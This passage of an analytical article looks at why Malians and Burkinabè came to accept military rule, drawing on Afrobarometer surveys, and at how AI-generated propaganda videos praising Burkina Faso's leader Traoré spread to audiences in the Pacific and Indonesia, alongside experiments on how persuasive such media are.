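But the driver may not blame the army. He could blame the jihadists, the French or the civilians who governed before 2020. People can see from daily life that something has gone wrong, but they still have to decide whose fault it is. The propaganda about France and Ukraine arming the attackers, described earlier, may therefore help Goïta more than a fake victory would, because it doesn't deny the fuel shortage and gives people someone else to blame.

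### The shift that came before the videos

Afrobarometer, a research network based in Ghana, interviews people face to face in dozens of African countries and asks whether they would approve of army rule. In the decade to 2022, the share who disapproved fell from 62 to 25 per cent in Burkina Faso and from 58 to 18 per cent in Mali, the steepest falls among the 30 countries it tracked, according to Afrobarometer's *African insights 2024* (2024). In the 2021 to 2023 surveys, 76 per cent of Malians and 70 per cent of Burkinabè approved, compared with an average of 28 per cent across 39 countries, according to Africa in Fact's *Familiarity breeds acceptance*.

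The AI videos of 2025 came too late to be the cause. The interviews in Burkina Faso ran from 20 September to 12 October 2022, more than two years before the surge, according to Afrobarometer's *Résumé des résultats* (2024). Mali's shift was already visible in its 2022 survey. That shift was quick, since a survey in March and April 2020, a few months before the first coup, had found strong rejection of military rule (Good Authority, 2020).

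Insecurity is a better explanation for Burkina Faso. The share of people there who named a security issue among the country's three main problems rose from 15 per cent in 2017 to 84 per cent in 2022, according to Africa in Fact's *Citizen perspectives on security, the state and military rule*. But insecurity can't be the whole explanation. In Gabon, only 20 per cent of people named a security issue in 2021, yet disapproval of military rule fell from 71 per cent that year to 21 per cent in 2024, after soldiers had taken power. A successful coup seems to bring acceptance, whether because people hope for better or because they become more careful about what they say.

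None of this rules out an effect from propaganda in general. Russian campaigns were active in the region before 2025, and the narrated slideshows that DFRLab studied in 2024 were already circulating. The new videos may also have helped keep opinion where it was, or pushed it further. Afrobarometer can't settle this for Burkina Faso, because its most recent survey there is from 2022.

That survey is also weak evidence about Traoré's own performance, because he seized power on 30 September, in the middle of the interviews, so people were mostly judging the rulers before him. In it, 81 per cent of Burkinabè thought the country was going in the wrong direction, 78 per cent disapproved of how the government ran the economy, and 74 per cent disapproved of its work against crime and insecurity. These figures do suggest that experience can turn people against a government, but they come from an unusual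 moment. *Coups and social trust* (2024) uses a survey that was under way during the same coup and finds that the coup made people trust one another more, probably in response to the uncertainty.

### Approval without results

In a later survey, from December 2024, only 25 per cent of Malians thought the government was handling violent conflict badly, down from 40 per cent in 2022. The military had by then governed for more than four years. Three months before the survey, JNIM had killed at least 77 people in the capital, Bamako, at a military school and the international airport.

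Nearly half of Malians said a family member had gone without needed medical care in the past year, yet two-thirds approved of the government's efforts to improve basic care (Afrobarometer, 2025). Unless respondents were afraid to criticize the government, many people whose families had gone without care still thought it was doing well on health care. They may have been comparing it with something worse, or giving it credit for trying. Either way, these answers are poor evidence that daily life corrects a government's claims.

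Other evidence supports this, with one exception. In the 2024 edition of Mali-Mètre, a survey run by a German foundation, nine in ten respondents thought the country was moving in the right direction. Researchers who interviewed Malians before and after the 2024 attacks instead described a "crisis of confidence", according to ADF Magazine's *Public crisis of confidence plagues Mali's junta after military losses* (2025). The US military publishes the magazine and has no reason to portray a government allied with Russia favorably. However, interviews can draw out doubts that people would not share with a stranger conducting a survey.

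### Answers given under a junta

Some Malians probably did hide their opinions. Bertelsmann Stiftung describes a country where threats have replaced due process, and Afrobarometer's interviewers ask their questions in person. But if 40 per cent of Malians were unhappy with how the government handled the conflict in 2024, as in 2022, three in eight of the unhappy would have had to lie for only 25 per cent to admit it.

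That is possible, but the same people also gave answers that were awkward to express under officers who had held no election. In the 2024 survey, 64 per cent of Malians still wanted to choose their leaders through elections, and 66 per cent rejected a president who abolishes elections and parliament and decides everything (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026, *Africans want elections but don’t trust electoral management bodies*). Malians also reported feeling safer in their homes and neighbourhoods than before the coup, and that question is less dangerous to answer honestly. Fear may therefore explain part of the approval, though probably not most of it.

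It would be a bigger problem in Burkina Faso, where the government has sent critics to the front. Surveys are also difficult to carry out there. Afrobarometer often needs a government permit, has suspended work in some countries because of hostile political conditions, and reports that some of its partners have faced reprisals. Burkina Faso was not among the 38 countries it surveyed in 2024 and 2025.

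War also affects who gets interviewed. In the 2022 Burkinabè survey, people in the Sahel region, in the insurgent-hit north, gave 4.7 per cent of the interviews but counted for only 0.7 per cent of the weighted results. The national average therefore barely reflects the people with the most direct knowledge of whether the army is winning.

### Admirers with only a screen

Traoré's imagined achievements have an audience well beyond Africa. Researchers at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw a sudden influx of posts about him in Vanuatu, Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands from early April 2025, and in Indonesia from late June. Most came from African community pages and creators' accounts. Some of these accounts had abruptly changed subject, including a fashion influencer and a comedy page that switched to posting almost nothing but praise of Traoré.

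Local users then turned the videos against their own governments. In April 2025, when Papua New Guinea's prime minister, James Marape, faced a vote of no confidence, a Facebook account posted a video holding up Traoré as a model for the country's next leader. More than 8,000 people shared it. Indonesian users contrasted the "young and bold" captain with a president they thought weak in tariff talks with Donald Trump. In another Papua New Guinean group, people believed a fictional video about an IMF plot to plunder Burkina Faso and used it to question their own country's mineral exports.

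These viewers cannot compare the video with a school or fuel pump in Burkina Faso. They know their own government's failings first-hand, which may make a distant alternative look better than it is. The Argentine experiments by Acemoglu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, give this idea some support.

In the first of these, people saw a chart of a fictitious country's economy under a democratic president. They then judged how it would have done under a different kind of government.

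| Kind of government | Economy would have done better | Economy would have done worse |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing populist | 47% | Under 30% |
| Left-wing populist | About 15% | Over 60% |
| Military | 22% | About 50% |

Argentines judged left-wing populists harshly after recent experience of them, but nearly half expected right-wing populists, whom they had not recently lived under, to do better. Military rule fits this pattern less well. It ended in 1983, and the average participant was 44 in 2023, so most had been children or not yet born. Yet few overrated it, perhaps because families and schools had passed on what it was like. It seems that people can doubt a regime they have not lived under if someone they trust has.

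The researchers told some participants that, according to academic studies, output would be 20 per cent lower after 25 years of authoritarian rule. This lowered expectations of such a government's economy by 0.11 standard deviations and support for authoritarian rule by 1.7 points on a 100-point index, though the drop in support was borderline statistically significant. The falls were larger for right-wing populism, at 0.16 standard deviations and 3.6 points.

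The second experiment used a real dictatorship, Augusto Pinochet's in Chile, and varied the source of the claims. Social media posts changed beliefs about authoritarian economies much less than academic studies and newspapers did, and their effect could have been due to chance. Negative claims also worked better than positive ones, so praise on social media looks weak. But the posts were tweets by little-known people with at most 15,000 followers, which makes them a poor stand-in for a film with music, a crowd and a hero.

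### Influencers and state television

Video does better. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Trevor Incerti and two colleagues built a working copy of TikTok and recruited more than 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. One group's feed included real videos by influencers who praise China, another's included real clips from Chinese state media, and a third group saw neither. Most participants could skip any video.

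The influencers made people think better of China, its economy, its culture and its political system. Each extra minute of their videos raised favourability by about 0.1 on a four-point scale. State media lowered it by about 0.05 a minute and made viewers angrier. The drop in favourability was statistically significant only among people who were free to scroll.

The influencers' most persuasive clips showed modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure, so Americans responded to evidence of performance in a country most of them presumably haven't seen for themselves. The state media clips that did the most harm criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power. Displays of strength that may deter people at home can evidently annoy people abroad. The influencers and broadcasters talked about different things, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the messenger from that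 of the message.

An earlier experiment in 19 countries, which shares an author with the TikTok study, found that watching CGTN, China's international broadcaster, improved attitudes towards China. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the TikTok study tested only Americans, who had reason to resent clips attacking their own country. Related work found that the people CGTN persuaded most were those least likely to choose to watch it, so it may reach few of the people it could persuade.

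Traoré's unofficial promoters resemble the influencers, since most have no visible tie to his government and many show buildings and factories. But the result may not carry over to them, because the Chinese cities in the videos exist and the researchers questioned people right after they watched. The videos also had no effect on whether people signed a petition condemning the Tiananmen massacre, even though they gave people a warmer opinion of China.

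### What applause abroad does at home

Foreign fans can't keep a ruler in office directly, and their enthusiasm may be shallower than it looks because they don't have to live under his rule. When Ghanaians cheered Captain Traoré at their president's inauguration, some commentators took it as an endorsement of military rule. CDD-Ghana's *What Do Ghanaians Say About Military Rule?* responded with survey figures, including 73 per cent support for democracy.

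The applause could still matter in Burkina Faso if people there hear of it and feel proud. Huang's Chinese experiments give mixed evidence. People thought less of their political system after learning how foreigners really saw China, so some of their support had rested on admiration that did not exist. But reading about the New Year gala's overseas fans showed no sign of making people like the government more.

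News of foreign admiration would also have to reach Burkinabè who never see the videos. In 2022, 64 per cent of Burkinabè, and 74 per cent of those in the countryside, said they never used the internet. Those shares have probably fallen since. Radio can reach many of the people who are offline, since 88 per cent of the population lived in a household with one, and a government can supervise radio far more easily than TikTok. A newsreader can truthfully announce that millions of people around the world have watched the president's speeches, without mentioning that some of the speeches are fake. A listener in a village can't check that either, because a country's reputation abroad, like its debt, isn't visible in daily life.
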